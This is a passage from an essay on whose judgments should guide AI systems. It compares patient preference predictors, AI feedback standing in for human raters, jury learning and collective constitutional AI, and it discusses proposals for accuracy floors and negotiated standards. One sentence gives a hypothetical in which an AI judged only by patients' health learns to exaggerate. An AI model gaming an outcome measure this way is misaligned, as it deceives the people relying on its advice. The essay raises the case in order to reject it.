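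This dilemma leaves out weak evidence scattered across thousands of messages. A model might combine that evidence, while a doctor in an emergency has no time to read it. But personal information helped digital twins mainly on familiar subjects such as politics and family, and many patients have never thought about life on a ventilator. The 78.5% figure comes from a fixed rule, so it isn't evidence that a P4 would work.

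Even an accurate P4 would not settle who should decide. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports that the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, warned that digital traces and recorded conversations don't automatically count as an expressed wish. Someone recorded joking about never wanting to end up on a machine wasn't deciding about treatment. So whether a record has authority depends on what people thought they were doing when they made it.

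Surrogates tend to want predictions as advice. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the use of predictors, but they commonly thought that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictors would be biased against minority groups. The five who wouldn't use one said they based decisions on the patient's best interests. That approach may not be unusual, since *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

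Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which decision gets made or who makes it. They suggest letting people state in advance whether they would want a surrogate or a predictor to decide. This seems the best answer where it is available, because the patient's actual choice gives the prediction an authority it would otherwise lack. But most people never fill in such a form, so hospitals would still need a default.

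### Language models in place of raters

AI developers have a stronger financial reason than hospitals to replace people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the outputs that human raters would otherwise rank. Coyne cites early studies in which this roughly matched or outperformed human feedback on benchmarks, at much lower cost. Such results are a good argument for replacing raters who extend the designers' judgments, and a reasonable one for replacing those who supply evidence. They don't bear on authority, because benchmarks don't measure whether anyone had a say.

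Jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues that Coyne describes, models each rater in a dataset to predict how they would judge a new case. The developer chooses a jury by deciding which people or groups should determine the verdict, and in what proportions. Coyne classes the method under authority because it makes explicit whose views count. But the jurors judged only the original cases, and a model predicts their votes on new ones. Since the developer also picks the jury, it is doubtful that the result carries the jurors' authority. The method does show minority views that an average would hide.

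Many predictors hide minority views. Suppose 80% of a town's residents want its chatbot to discuss a local dispute and 20% don't. A model that predicts the majority answer for everyone is correct for 80% of residents, but its predictions show no disagreement. A company that relied on it would overlook the residents who have a reason to object. Real predictors are less crude, but digital twins also give less varied answers than the people they imitate.

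Another option is to ask people about principles and let a model apply them. In constitutional AI, a model judges outputs by written principles, which the designers normally choose. In a variation called collective constitutional AI, a body of outsiders, selected to be representative or otherwise legitimate, chooses them. Coyne notes that the model then extends that body's judgments instead of the designers'. The model's verdict on a new case is a prediction of what the body would say, but the body actually adopted the principle. Courts similarly apply laws that a parliament passed. The analogy is closer if the body continues to meet and can overrule the model, since a parliament can change a law when it dislikes how courts apply it.

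### Standards that don't depend on preferences

On some matters, neither recorded nor predicted preferences seem to be the right target. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should train an AI to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer. Beyond these requirements, the AI would adapt to people's preferences on matters such as tone and real trade-offs, like growth against conservation. They hold that accuracy depends on the facts, so developers should measure it with tools such as forecasting scores, not raters' approval. The invented study would therefore count against Answer B, however many raters liked the answer.

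As an alternative, Kazeev and Phan consider asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They call this a real but partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs can still distort the answer, and truth still matters only because somebody prefers it. Judging an AI by results isn't enough either. Patients who are overconfident about a treatment may stick to it better, so an AI judged only by their health would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan would forbid such lies even if an idealised humanity endorsed them.

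Kazeev and Phan are right that votes don't decide what is accurate. But facts don't determine what an AI should use them for, and they accept the same point about competence. Advice on education could aim at higher earnings, more autonomy or better citizenship, and the user's goal decides which result counts. They also defend the floor partly as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. That is a hypothetical response, so Kazeev and Phan exclude such responses from the test of accuracy but still use them to explain why accuracy should be a limit. Their other defence, that accuracy and honesty help people achieve almost any goal, doesn't rely on hypothetical responses.

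In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose instead aligning an AI with standards suited to its role, such as being a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. They regard ratings as information about whether an output meets a standard. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show that the model should generate them, and a fair procedure might give copyright holders a veto. Adding more users' ratings, or predicting them perfectly, would still leave copyright holders out of the decision.

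If negotiation takes too many resources or produces no agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Dworkin's objection applies to such a norm, so it has to be justified by its fairness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest letting people use separate systems where one person's AI barely affects anyone else, which avoids the need for agreement.

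Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, calls it a "non-starter" to base morality on real agreements, because none is inclusive, informed and rational enough. An agreement between imperfect people can still bind those who made it, so rules for a chatbot don't have to meet such a high standard. But Kazeev and Phan point out that people who accept practices such as bribery might negotiate a standard that allows those practices. The floor they propose would limit what an agreement can permit, though somebody must still decide what belongs in it.

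### People nobody asked

The moral case for using recorded judgments applies to far fewer records than developers have. In ordinary RLHF, a company hires the raters, writes their instructions and decides how to combine their votes. Kazeev and Phan observe that aligning an AI to "aggregate preference" in practice means aligning it to whichever preferences the developer happened to sample with its annotation budget. Someone in a country where the company hired no raters has no more say when the AI learns from recorded judgments than when it learns from predicted ones.

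Random selection is fairer to people left off a panel, because everyone had the same chance of taking part. But no panel can include a baby or someone born in 2090. Recorded judgments protect them only if the people who gave those judgments care about them, while a hypothetical target can at least include what they would probably want. This may prevent an AI from ignoring them, though it doesn't give them a say.

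People who do take part may also have had little freedom in forming their views. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) describes consent as both extremely important and often suspicious, and discusses preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances. For example, a worker who has never had a safe workplace may not ask for one. Asking what the worker would want after experiencing better conditions can reveal the problem. But the worker may still reject that answer, and an AI that overrode the rejection would make the same mistake as the buyer who wants the painting for $100.

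If a developer can reach the adults whose answers it wants, being able to predict those answers is a poor reason not to ask. It can't ask them about millions of outputs, but it can ask which kinds of question they would let a model answer for them, as Shalowitz and colleagues suggest for patients. Someone might accept predictions of their views on the length of a reply but insist on voting about political bias. People's permission would mean more if they could see the predictions, correct them and withdraw that permission.
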